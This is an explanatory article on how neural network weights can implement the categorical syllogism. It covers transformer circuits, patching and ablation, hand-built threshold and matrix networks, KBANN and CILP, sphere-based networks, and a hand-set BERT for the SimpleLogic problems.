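# Circuits for the Categorical Syllogism in Neural Network Weights, and How to Verify Them in Trained Models

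## What it means for weights to implement a syllogism

A categorical syllogism is a deductive argument with two premises and a conclusion. The premises share one term, and the conclusion joins the two terms they do not share. Aristotle worked out the theory of such arguments more than two thousand years ago. This is one of the simplest:

> C belongs to A. All A have B. Therefore C has B.

Lassie is a dog and all dogs have lungs, so Lassie has lungs. The argument works just as well with made-up words. If Mibo is a torvel and all torvels have drens, then Mibo has drens, and you can accept this without knowing what a dren is.

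Neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, can complete arguments like these, although nobody writes the rule of inference into them. Training adjusts a network's weights and biases, a large collection of numbers, until its outputs are right. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks. Its questions here are which of those numbers carry out the inference, and how to tell whether they do so or reach the right answer another way. In this field, a circuit is a subset of a network's components or weights, with their connections, that researchers claim carries out a stated computation.

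In the argument above, C is the member, A is the category, and B is the property. "C belongs to A" is the membership premise, and "all A have B" is the rule premise. A is also the middle term, which appears in both premises but not in the conclusion.

### Individuals, classes and invalid forms

If we replace the individual Lassie with a class, terriers, the argument becomes "all terriers are dogs; all dogs have lungs; so all terriers have lungs". Medieval logicians called this form Barbara. It is also called AAA-1, where each A stands for a universal affirmative statement (not the category A) and the 1 stands for the arrangement of the terms.

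Aristotle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Aristotle’s Logic*, gave the same analysis to "Socrates is an animal" and "Humans are animals". Modern logic separates them:

In the individual form, B(c) follows from A(c) and the premise that A(x) → B(x) for every x. In Barbara, the premises are that C(x) → A(x) for every x and that A(x) → B(x) for every x, and it follows that C(x) → B(x) for every x.

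A syllogism about an individual c takes two steps. The first instantiates the general rule by substituting c for x, which gives "if c is an A, then c has B". The second combines this conditional with the premise that c is an A to conclude that c has B. Barbara chains two general rules into a third, which can itself serve as a premise.

In *The Principles of Mathematics*, Russell (1903) credited Giuseppe Peano with insisting on the distinction between membership in a class and inclusion of one class in another. He pointed out that inclusion is transitive while membership is not. For example, Socrates is a man and men are a class, but Socrates is not a class. Russell also observed that "x is a man implies x is mortal", for all x, asserts a class of implications rather than a single one, which is why a syllogism about an individual needs an instantiation step.

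The distinction matters for networks because a circuit that merely follows links from word to word would treat Lassie and the terriers the same way. It would reach the right conclusion about both, but it would also conclude from "Lassie is a dog" and "dogs are a species" that Lassie is a species.

Rearranging the terms of a valid argument can make it invalid, even if the words stay the same. An example is "All dogs have lungs, Garfield has lungs, so Garfield is a dog." Garfield is a cat, so the premises are true and the conclusion is false. One such counterexample is enough to show that a form is invalid, and Aristotle used counterexamples to disprove forms like this one. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (2026) counts 256 forms of syllogism, of which 24 are valid, so a network that accepted every form would be wrong about 232 of them.

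### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of units, each of which computes one number from the numbers it receives. The unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products together, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function f:

> output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice for f is the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, inputs of 1 and 1 give a sum of 0.5, which the ReLU returns unchanged. If the second input is 2 instead, the sum is −0.5 and the unit outputs zero. Without activation functions, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

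Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that units produce on a particular input, so they change from one input to the next.

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) describes this architecture in a way that suits the search for circuits. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, its embedding. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back, so what it writes stays available to later layers unless a layer in between deletes it.

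Two kinds of layer do the reading and writing. Attention layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions. A head has a query-key matrix, which decides where it reads, and an output-value matrix, which decides what it writes. For a position with vector x reading from a position with vector y, the head computes the score

> xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

and converts the scores for all the available positions into attention weights that add up to one. It then adds W_O W_V y to the residual stream of the reading position, in proportion to the attention weight on y. The other kind, the MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), consists of ordinary units with an activation function and works on each position separately. At the end an unembedding matrix turns the last position's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

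Elhage and colleagues omit biases from their equations because biases can always be folded into the weights by keeping one dimension fixed at one. "The weights" often means both weights and biases.

### Where the premises sit

A network can only use a premise that it has somewhere. Either the premise stands in the prompt, and the network holds it as activations while it processes that text, or training has put it into the weights. Two premises with two possible homes give four arrangements, two of them mixed:

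| Membership premise | Rule premise | Example prompt | What the circuit has to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| prompt | prompt | "Mibo is a torvel. All torvels have drens. Mibo has" | match the two mentions of A, copy B |
| weights | weights | "Lassie has" | look up A from C, then look up B from A |
| prompt | weights | "Mibo is a dog. Mibo has" | carry A to where C is, then look up B |
| weights | prompt | "All dogs have drens. Lassie has" | look up A from C, find A in the prompt, copy B |

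When both premises are in the prompt, the weights need a general procedure for connecting sentences, but no information about torvels. One such procedure starts at the final "Mibo has", finds the earlier "Mibo", reads "torvel" from beside it, finds the other "torvel" and copies "drens". Each step moves information between token positions, which only attention heads can do in a transformer. Some query-key matrix must also score matches between two mentions of the same word highly, whatever the word is. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained transformers on inputs that contained both facts, such as "Bob is big", and rules, such as "Big people are rough". The facts and rules were generated afresh for each example so that memorising any particular rule would not help.

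When both premises are stored in the weights, the prompt contains no premises to match. The simplest stored association that Elhage and colleagues describe is that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", which the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices can encode without any other layer. A syllogism needs two associations in sequence. The step from Lassie to dog has to write its result into the residual stream before the layer that holds the step from dog to lungs reads from it. A network that stored the two steps in the wrong order of layers would contain both premises, so it could still fail to combine them. It could also have stored a direct association from Lassie to lungs, in which case it would reach the right answer without a syllogism.

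The mixed arrangements need both attention and a lookup, but in opposite orders. Attention comes first if the rule is in the weights. If the membership is in the weights, the lookup has to finish before attention can search the prompt for the category. A circuit found for one arrangement is therefore no evidence about the others, even within one model.

Testing also differs, because an experimenter can remove a premise from a prompt by deleting a sentence, but removing one from the weights requires editing them or training another network on data that omits the fact.

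### Two hypotheses

Suppose a network gets these problems right. It may be implementing the rule. In that case it gives the conclusion for any terms, including combinations that never occurred in its training data, and its answer depends on both premises. The dependence runs through the middle term: change "torvels" to "glips" in the rule premise alone and the inference breaks, although "drens" is still there to copy. The network also withholds the conclusion when a premise is missing or the form is invalid. (A language model gives every token some probability, so withholding can only mean that B gains no advantage over other candidate words.)

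This standard is modest because it concerns one inference. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* sets a much higher standard, under which a network reaches the symbolic level only if it judges every valid syllogism correctly and constructs counterexamples to the invalid ones.

The rival hypothesis is that the network is a statistical approximation, which matches the rule on familiar data without implementing it. It might rely on a stored link between C and B, a tendency to answer with the last noun in the prompt, or something less obvious. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines a statistical feature as any statistic of a problem that correlates strongly with its answer. Its simplest example is the number of rules in the problem, because a larger set of rules is more likely to contain a chain that proves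 a given statement.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, describe a hypothetical language model that approximates logical inference with only two copying circuits. One outputs whichever name has appeared only once in the text. The other, an induction head circuit, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. When the prompt is "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," the name circuit produces "Sam" and the induction circuit then copies "made dinner", which gives a valid conclusion. If the second sentence is changed to "Sam made dinner", the same circuits produce "Ann had lunch", which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

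They then tested 13 open-weight base models (models trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions) on 7,600 valid and 7,600 invalid prompts built this way. Most of the models produced the copied string on most prompts of both kinds. A few produced it less often on the invalid prompts, but inspection found irrelevant or invalid answers very similar to the copied string, with the wrong tense or two predicates mixed up, and no sign that these models had detected the fallacy. The problems are conditional arguments, not categorical syllogisms, and Chan and colleagues warn against applying findings about base models to models trained to follow instructions. Still, the Garfield case is closely parallel, because a network that copies whatever accompanied the repeated word will output "dog" when given "all dogs have lungs" and "Garfield has lungs".

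### Why test accuracy does not decide between them

A test set is a finite sample of problems, usually drawn in the same way as the training data. Any statistical feature that holds in the training data will also hold in the test set, so a network that relies on it scores as well as one that follows the rule. Zhang and colleagues found a clear example in BERT, an early transformer. Some setting of BERT's weights solves their problems perfectly, yet the trained model scored almost perfectly on test problems drawn from its training distribution and failed on other samples of the same kind of problem.

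Clark and colleagues, whose models reached 99% accuracy, claimed only that transformers can emulate the input-output behaviour of a formal reasoner. They left open whether the models were "reasoning". Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 large language models and found that some of them performed perfectly on symbolic inference. This result does not settle the question either, because many mechanisms could produce the same outputs.

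Better behavioural tests help a good deal. Nonsense words prevent a model from using stored links between C and B, and deleting or swapping premises exposes the cruder kinds of copying. But each test rules out only the shortcuts its designer thought of. The difference between the hypotheses also becomes less clear when the template is narrow enough. For example, "find the word that occurs in both sentences, then output the predicate the rule links to it" is a trick for one sentence pattern, but it also implements the syllogism on that pattern.

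Real networks can also fall between the two. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a circuit for Barbara in GPT-2 Medium, a small, older language model. They found one using letters as terms, and it still mattered when they substituted real words. But it could not by itself restore the model's performance when the premises contradicted common knowledge, as in "all people are blond". Kim and colleagues suspect interference from other attention heads that carry beliefs about the world. If so, the network has something like the rule alongside those beliefs.

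### Finding a circuit

To study more than a network's outputs, researchers intervene on the network while it runs. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the effect. Kim and colleagues use a clean prompt, "All C are A. All A are B. Therefore, all C are", and a corrupted one in which an unrelated letter replaces the second A: "All C are A. All Q are B. Therefore, all C are". (Their paper uses different letters for the terms.) On each prompt they measure the logit of B minus the logit of A, which is positive when the model prefers the right answer, B, over the middle term, A.

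Suppose the difference is +3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces the output of one attention head with that head's output on the clean prompt. If the difference rises to +1, patching the head has reversed half of the drop, so the head carries information that depends on the two mentions of A being the same. If the difference stays at −1, the head probably isn't involved. Repeating this for every head shows where the match between the premises affects the difference.

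Ablation removes a component's contribution. Setting the component's output to zero can put a network into a state it never normally enters, so experimenters often substitute the component's average output over many prompts. For example, a model might have ten heads, three of which are thought to make it predict B. If the model stops predicting B when the outputs of those three are replaced with their averages, the three are necessary for the prediction. They are sufficient if the model still predicts B when only the other seven are averaged.

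Both results hold only for the inputs tested. A head that helps to parse every sentence is necessary for syllogisms, but also for nearly everything else. The heads that pass the sufficiency test may not be sufficient on their own, because the average output of the other seven heads still contains whatever all the prompts have in common, such as their sentence pattern. Passing both tests also doesn't establish which hypothesis is true. The two copying circuits that Chan and colleagues describe would be necessary and sufficient on a set of valid prompts, since their imagined model contains nothing else. Only invalid prompts would reveal that the circuits are copying.

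*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard of sufficiency, under which the important parts must be enough whichever combination of unimportant parts is removed. If two heads outside the circuit push the answer in opposite directions, removing both may change nothing, while removing only one would spoil the result. The paper's method therefore searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage.

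### Explaining a circuit

A list of necessary and sufficient heads shows where a computation happens but not how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. Patching and ablation help mainly with decomposition and validation. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes features (the properties a network represents), circuits, and the algorithms that circuits implement. Because researchers can identify the right circuit and still be wrong about its algorithm, they test proposed algorithms with interchange interventions, which swap the internal value that is supposed to represent, say, the category.

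A parameter-level account goes further and derives the behaviour from the values of the weights and biases. Such accounts are rare. Bushnaq and colleagues write that the field has learned a lot about the representations inside networks but little about how parameters and nonlinearities compute with them. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, only a few of which should matter on any given input. They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, and they present the resulting matrices as a basis for further analysis.

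The extra work makes it possible to predict behavior on inputs that nobody has run. For example, suppose a head matches "torvel" to "torvels" when both premises are in the prompt. Patching can show that this head matters for the words in the experiment. Multiplying out its query-key matrix with the embeddings could then check whether every category word in the vocabulary scores higher against its own plural than against any other word, by a large enough margin that the plural gets most of the attention. If so, and if the rest of the prompt cannot change the scores by more than that margin, the matching step works for every category word in the vocabulary, including those that were never tested.

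## Small networks whose weights are set by hand

A parameter-level account is hard to extract from a trained network, but someone who sets a network's weights by hand already has one. The smallest networks that complete the syllogism need only threshold units, which output 1 ("fire") if the weighted sum of their inputs plus a bias is positive, and 0 otherwise.

### Both premises in the weights

Let x_C be an input that is 1 when the question is about Lassie and 0 when it isn't. Two units follow it:

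> A fires (h_A = 1) if x_C − 0.5 > 0
>
> B fires (y_B = 1) if h_A − 0.5 > 0

The weight of 1 from C to A encodes the membership premise, "Lassie is a dog". The weight of 1 from A to B encodes the rule premise, "all dogs have lungs". When x_C is 1, the first sum is 0.5, so A fires. The second sum is then also 0.5, so B fires too. When x_C is 0, both sums are −0.5 and neither unit fires. If we set either weight to 0, B never fires, as it should when a premise is missing.

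A second network could have a single weight of 1 running directly from C to B, and the same bias of −0.5. It gives the same output as the first for both inputs, so no test of outputs can tell the two apart. An intervention can, because holding h_A at 0 while x_C is 1 turns B off in the first network, while the second has no A to hold. The first network also needs fewer changes to B when we add inputs. If we add one for a second dog, Rex, with a weight of 1 into A, the network outputs that Rex has lungs without any new weight into B.

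The chain runs in only one direction. "All dogs have lungs" and "this animal has no lungs" together imply that the animal is not a dog, but forcing y_B to 0 does not change h_A. *Exploring structures of inferential mechanisms through simplistic digital circuits* (Sileno and Dessalles, 2025) makes this point about logic gates in general. In standard logic, a conditional is equivalent to its contrapositive (if not B, then not A), whereas a gate only computes its output from its inputs. Inferring "not A" from "not B" takes extra units that represent the negated statements. An output of 0 from B therefore means that the network has not derived B, rather than that B is false.

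### The premises as inputs

In the next design the premises can vary. Let p₁ be 1 if the membership premise is given and p₂ be 1 if the rule premise is given. The conclusion unit fires if p₁ + p₂ − 1.5 > 0:

| p₁ (C belongs to A) | p₂ (all A have B) | Sum with bias | Conclusion (C has B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

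This is an AND gate. Any bias between −1 and −2 would work as well.

The gate is correct, but its sum doesn't depend on the middle term, A. If someone connected p₂ to "all glips have drens" instead of "all torvels have drens", the unit would still fire, although it shouldn't. The designer matched the two mentions of A when deciding which sentences to connect to which gate.

So the design needs a separate gate for every ordered triple of terms. If the terms are letters of the alphabet, there are 26 choices for C, then 25 for A and 24 for B, which makes 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 gates. Each conclusion "C has B" can come about through 24 different middle terms, so 24 gates feed each of the 650 conclusion units, which fire if at least one of their gates does. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words the number of gates is about 125 trillion. The gates also share no weights, so setting the gate for dogs correctly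 does nothing for torvels. (Attention heads avoid this problem by applying the same weights at every position, so that one query-key matrix can match arbitrary terms.)

### Two matrices and a threshold

With more members and categories, the first design becomes a pair of matrices. The membership matrix M has a column for each member and a row for each category:

| M | Lassie | Garfield | Nemo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
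| dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| mammal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| fish | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rule matrix R has a column for each category and a row for each property:

| R | dog | mammal | fish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lungs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| gills | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The vector x = (1, 0, 0) represents Lassie. Then Mx = (1, 1, 0), which means dog and mammal but not fish, and R(Mx) = (2, 0). A threshold at 0.5 turns this into (1, 0), which means lungs but no gills. The first entry of R(Mx) is 2 because Lassie has lungs both as a dog and as a mammal. In general, the entry for B and C in the product RM is the number of middle terms through which "C has B" follows, and the threshold turns any positive count into 1.

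For the alphabet, the two matrices need 1,300 weights in all (650 each, if no letter pairs with itself), compared with 15,600 gates. However, the premises are stored in the weights, so a new premise requires a new weight, whereas the gates take any combination of premises as input.

We could also multiply the matrices in advance and keep only RM, which links members directly to properties. RM would give the same answers as the separate matrices until somebody changed a rule. Adding "all mammals have drens" to R means setting one entry to 1, which gives drens to both Lassie and Garfield. In RM, we would have to set a separate entry for every mammal.

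### Rules as sums of outer products

So far each category has had a unit to itself. If categories are instead vectors in a shared space, a rule has to link one vector to another. Let a be the vector for the category and b the vector for the property. The outer product b aᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is bᵢaⱼ, and it stores the rule "all A have B". To store several rules, add their matrices:

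> R = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying R by the first category's vector gives

> R a₁ = b₁(a₁·a₁) + b₂(a₂·a₁) + …

If the category vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, every term after the first is zero and the result is exactly b₁. But a space of d dimensions can hold at most d such vectors, so with more categories than dimensions, some vectors must overlap and their rules interfere with each other.

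In two dimensions, the vectors dog = (1, 0) and fish = (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6. The property vectors are lungs = (1, 0) and gills = (0, 1). Storing "all dogs have lungs" and "all fish have gills" gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying this matrix by the dog vector gives 1 for lungs and 0.6 for gills. A threshold of 0.5 therefore produces the conclusion that dogs have gills, which the premises do not imply. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the error.

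Now store a third rule, "all tadpoles have gills", with tadpole = (0.6, −0.8). The gills row becomes (1.2, 0), and the scores are:

| Category | Lungs | Gills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 1 | 1.2 |
| fish | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| tadpole | 0.6 | 0.72 |

No threshold on the gills score can fix this, because dogs score higher than both animals that have gills. Dogs score highest because they resemble both fish and tadpoles in this space, and the resemblances add up. Two dimensions are still enough for all three rules. A gills unit with weights (−1, 0) and a bias of 0.8 gives −0.2 for dogs and 0.2 for fish and tadpoles. The error comes from simply adding the rules together, and training might well find the better weights.

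Adding dimensions reduces interference between categories. Two random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in magnitude. If 100 categories have B, their overlaps with an unrelated category partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3 in magnitude, which a threshold can still reject. With 1,000 such categories, the interference is about 1, as large as the signal from a correctly stored rule.

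### From McCulloch and Pitts to CILP

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced networks of threshold units in 1943. In their model, as Dehghani (2026) reconstructs it in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, each unit is on or off at each time step. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs, and none of its inhibitory inputs, were active one step earlier. With two inputs, a threshold of two gives AND and a threshold of one gives OR. The weighted sums used above are a later generalisation, in which a negative weight lowers the sum but does not automatically prevent the unit from firing. Because every unit takes one step, the chain from C through A to B would take two steps.

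McCulloch and Pitts worked from logical expressions to networks that realise them, and from networks to the propositions that their activity realises. The constructions in this section take the first direction, and mechanistic interpretability takes the second. Every true-or-false function of finitely many inputs has a McCulloch-Pitts network that realises it, but, as Dehghani points out, the proof doesn't show how to learn the network, and the number of units can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

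*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a system that translates rules into weights automatically. Supporting facts become input units, intermediate conclusions hidden units, and final conclusions output units. In our syllogism, these are C, A and B respectively. When several rules lead to the same conclusion, each rule gets its own hidden unit, like the 24 gates for each pair of letters. The rules may not form cycles or contain variables, which the learning algorithms of the time could not handle. "All dogs have lungs" would therefore become "lungs if dog", which the network applies to one animal at a time.

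KBANN then adds links with weights near zero, so that the network can learn things the rules leave out, and trains the whole network on examples by backpropagation. This standard method adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error. It needs a smooth activation function, and KBANN uses the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the weighted sum including the bias. With this function, the AND gate above would output 0.62 for two premises (s = 0.5) and 0.38 for one (s = −0.5), which are too close together to give a clear answer. Multiplying the gate's weights and bias by ten changes these outputs to 0.993 and 0.007.

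A related tradition starts from logic programs, which are lists of facts and if-then rules. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) describes the CORE method, in which the network computes one round of inference. It takes the statements that are currently true and outputs the program's facts and the conclusion of every rule whose conditions those statements satisfy. The output becomes the next input until nothing changes. For a program with the fact C and the rules "A if C" and "B if A", the rounds produce {C}, then {C, A}, then {C, A, B}, which is stable.

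The original aim was to prove theorems quickly by running many inferences in parallel. CILP, which d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha published in 1999, added differentiable activation functions so that backpropagation could train the network after the rules were in place. All these systems use a separate unit for each statement. d'Avila Garcez and Odense note that rules with variables can therefore require infinitely many units, or impractically many even when the domain is finite. The 15,600 gates are an example of this problem.

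### Reading the rules back after training

Training a KBANN network changes the weights that encode the inserted rules. To check what was left of those rules, Towell, Craven and Shavlik extracted modified versions of them from trained networks, along with rules for features that the networks had constructed during training (*Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, 1991). *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reports that, on two problems from molecular biology, rules extracted from trained networks closely reproduced those networks' accuracy.

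Their method groups a unit's incoming links by weight, replaces each weight with its group's average, and discards groups that make no difference to whether the unit fires. It then retrains the biases and writes each unit as a rule of the form "if M of these N conditions hold". Suppose training moves the two weights of our AND gate to 1.1 and 0.9. The method groups them, averages them back to 1 and produces "if 2 of the 2 premises hold, then the conclusion". If the weights drift to 1.7 and 0.4 instead, the membership premise alone gives 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.2, so the unit fires without the rule premise. The method discards the second link because it no longer makes any difference. The extracted rule, "if the membership premise holds, then the conclusion", would show that the gate no longer requires both premises.

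The names on such rules depend on Towell and Shavlik's explicit assumption that training does not significantly alter what each unit stands for. They found that the meanings in their trained networks "usually are quite stable", but cite earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general. d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that enough training may erase the inserted knowledge altogether, since no theorem guarantees that it survives.

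The extraction is also limited as evidence about mechanism, because averaging the weights and retraining the biases alters the network. The final rules describe a simplified copy exactly, but the original only approximately. I think the KBANN results show that rules usually remain recognisable in networks that started with them. Extracting rules from networks that start from random weights is much harder, because nobody knows in advance which unit should stand for the category.

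### Categories as regions

Geometry offers another way to build in the rule. Represent each class as a sphere with a centre and a radius r, and let "all A have B" mean that A's sphere lies inside the sphere of things that have B. With d(A, B) for the distance between the centres, the condition is

> d(A, B) + r_A ≤ r_B

If C lies inside A and A lies inside B, then C must lie inside B. The direct distance from C to B is at most the distance by way of A, so

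> d(C, B) + r_C ≤ d(C, A) + r_C + d(A, B) ≤ r_A + d(A, B) ≤ r_B

For example, let A have its centre at (0, 0) and radius 2, C its centre at (1, 0) and radius 0.5, and B its centre at (0, 1) and radius 4. The premises hold because 1 + 0.5 ≤ 2 and 1 + 2 ≤ 4. The network does not need to store the conclusion separately, because the distance from C to B is about 1.41 and 1.41 + 0.5 ≤ 4.

*An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (Dong, Liò and colleagues, 2026) represents an individual as a circle with a minimal radius, so the syllogism about Lassie becomes three nested circles, with Lassie as the smallest. This treats membership as a kind of inclusion, which works here, but with the premise "dogs are a species" it would again imply that Lassie is a species.

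Sphere Neural Networks use these regions to test syllogisms of every form. *Neural Reasoning for Sure Through Constructing Explainable Models* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2025) describes a version that searches for a counterexample in hyperbolic space (a curved space). For Barbara, it would try to place C inside A, A inside B, and C not inside B. It starts with three coinciding spheres, holds one fixed, and moves and resizes the others in small steps that reduce the violation of each required relation. If that fails, it restarts once with a different sphere fixed. Dong and colleagues prove that this procedure finds any existing counterexample in a single pass, or epoch, so the syllogism is valid if the search fails. Their program judged all 256 forms correctly in each of nine settings, from 2 to 3,000 dimensions. Valid forms took about 18 seconds on average and invalid ones about 3.5.

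The network needed no training data, but it differs from the others in this section because it computes new centres and radii for each problem and relies on a search procedure that people designed and proved correct. It is closer to a theorem prover that uses gradual descent than to a network whose weights encode a syllogism.

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) go further in *Non-Zero Radius* and suggest that the lack of a radius limits conventional networks. They regard an ordinary vector as a sphere of radius zero. They propose a unit that outputs max{0, d(A, B) + r_A − r_B}, which is zero exactly when sphere A lies inside sphere B. But the 2025 program stores each sphere as a vector with one extra coordinate for the radius, so vectors can hold a radius. The threshold units at the start of this section also implement their syllogism exactly without a radius.

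### Euler Net and the case against training

Euler Net, an earlier network by Wang, Jamnik and Liò, learns from examples instead. It takes two images, each showing a premise as two coloured circles. The colour that appears in both images represents the middle term. Two convolutional networks (a type suited to images) turn the images into vectors. The output has four numbers, one for each way the remaining two circles can be related: inside, containing, overlapping or apart. After training on 80,000 examples, Euler Net reached 99.8% accuracy on 8,000 test problems.

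*Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* reports that Euler Net's accuracy fell to 56% on circles of random size and position. The researchers then had the system generate random problems, collect its own mistakes and train on them mixed with older examples. After 19 rounds, it reached 97.8%. This improved network scored only 76% on 14,000 problems built from WordNet, a database of word meanings, although it was perfect on 8 of the 24 valid forms. Euler Net could also wrongly answer that the blue circle contained the red one when given two images that each contained a single green circle.

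The paper, by the three designers of Sphere Neural Networks, concludes that training on data can never produce exact syllogistic reasoning. I don't think its arguments establish this.

One of them is that training data cannot separate all 24 valid forms. In Euler Net's pictures, "some A are B" fits several arrangements of circles, so different forms can have the same training examples. For language models, the argument is that Barbara's premises support two conclusions, "all C are B" and the weaker "some C are B" (assuming that there are any C). Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities that sum to one, cannot give both "all" and "some" a probability of 100%. Both problems come from particular input and output formats, and a network that judges each proposed conclusion separately can accept both conclusions. A form takes only eight bits to specify, two for the kind of each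 of its three statements and two for the arrangement of its terms, so some network of threshold units accepts exactly the 24 valid forms.

Another argument is that image networks learn to fill in missing parts of objects, while a reasoner must not add anything to the premises. The single green circles are good evidence that Euler Net had this problem. When the researchers trained it to flag such images, it still completed some semicircles into full circles, and they argue that the list of unintended inputs is endless. That is a reason to distrust any finite test, but it doesn't show that no trained network is exact, since weights can be right for inputs that nobody has listed.

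The paper also argues that training stops once accuracy reaches 100%, so it no longer pushes the model towards correct reasoning. Its example is OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5, which judged all 256 forms correctly when the terms were long random strings but gave wrong explanations for 25 of them. But training can continue past 100% accuracy, because the loss it minimises can keep falling after every answer is right. Also, a model's written explanation is not a direct record of the computation behind its answer.

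For the AND gate, training does find exact weights. It starts with both weights and the bias at zero and goes through the four rows of the table in order, repeating as needed. If the unit fails to fire when it should, training adds the inputs to the weights and 1 to the bias. If the unit fires when it shouldn't, training subtracts the same amounts. After ten corrections, the weights are 2 and 1 and the bias is −2, which gives the right output in all four cases. Dehghani notes that this kind of error correction provably succeeds in finitely many steps whenever a single threshold unit can separate the cases.

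The gate is an easy case because four examples cover every possible input. With an open vocabulary, the training data can only be a sample, and many settings of the weights will fit it. Some of those settings may be exact and others are not, but the paper does not show that training must always produce an inexact one.

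## A BERT model with hand-set weights and one trained on the same problems

Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand to solve every problem in a small family of logic problems, then trained the same architecture on hundreds of thousands of problems from that family. Because the hand-set weights solve every problem, the trained model's errors cannot come from a lack of capacity.

### SimpleLogic

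SimpleLogic is a family of problems about one person, Alice. Each problem gives some facts ("Alice is tame"), some rules ("If tame, then friendly") and a query ("Alice is friendly?"). The answer is true if the query follows from the facts and rules, and false otherwise. A rule has one to three conditions, which must all hold for it to apply. Each problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a fixed list of 150, with up to four rules per adjective, so a problem has at most 120 rules. The adjectives are only labels, so the rules can be arbitrary, such as "If messy and ugly, then inquisitive".

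Each problem has a depth from 0 to 6. If the query follows, the depth is the number of steps in the shallowest proof. If it doesn't, the depth is how far back from the query one must search before every attempted proof has failed.

The syllogism is a problem of depth 1, with the fact A, the rule "if A, then B" and the query B. This version is simpler than the full syllogism because the member, C, is always Alice. The network doesn't have to match two mentions of C, and it doesn't have to instantiate a general statement because the rule is already about Alice. It still has to match the two mentions of A and ignore any irrelevant rules.

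### The hand-set weights

The hand-set BERT carries out forward chaining. In each round, it adds the conclusions of all applicable rules to the facts, as in the CORE method. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer performs one round.

Every adjective has a signature, a vector of 60 numbers with length one. A signature's dot product with itself is therefore 1, and Zhang and colleagues require the dot product of any two different signatures to be below 0.5. They draw random vectors until all the pairs pass, which takes at most 200 tries. Some overlap is unavoidable with 150 signatures in 60 dimensions. This overlap caused errors when rules were added together in one matrix, but it doesn't here because attention picks out the best match.

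The parsing layer turns each rule into a vector with four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds an adjective's signature and a truth bit, which is 1 if the network has established the adjective and 0 if it hasn't. The layer fills empty condition slots with conditions that are always true. A fact becomes a rule with only such conditions, and the query B becomes "if B, then B". For every adjective A that occurs as a condition, the layer also adds a placeholder, "if false, then A", whose conclusion never becomes true.

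Three attention heads then look up the three conditions. Each head compares its condition with the conclusion of every vector, including its own:

> score = β × (condition's signature · conclusion's signature + ¼ × conclusion's truth bit)

β is a large constant. There are four cases:

| Conclusion | Score |
| --- | --- |
| same adjective, true | 1.25β |
| same adjective, not established | β |
| different adjective, true | below 0.75β |
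| different adjective, not established | below 0.5β |

The head copies the truth bit from wherever its attention goes. Several rules can have the same conclusion and one success is enough, so the quarter makes a true mention of A score higher than a false one. The limit of 0.5 on the dot products keeps this bonus from lifting a different adjective above the right one. The placeholders are needed because attention weights always add up to one, so if no vector had A as its conclusion, the attention would go to some other adjective and the head might copy a 1 from it.

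BERT divides the scores by 8 (the square root of the head's 64 dimensions) before converting them into attention weights. Zhang and colleagues require β to be greater than 300 ln 10, or about 691. The best match then scores higher than any worse kind of match by at least β/4, which is about 21.6 after the division. Since the conversion is exponential, the best match gets more than two billion times as much attention as a worse one. The proof assumes much less than this, only that a head returns at least 0.8 for a true condition and at most 0.2 for any other.

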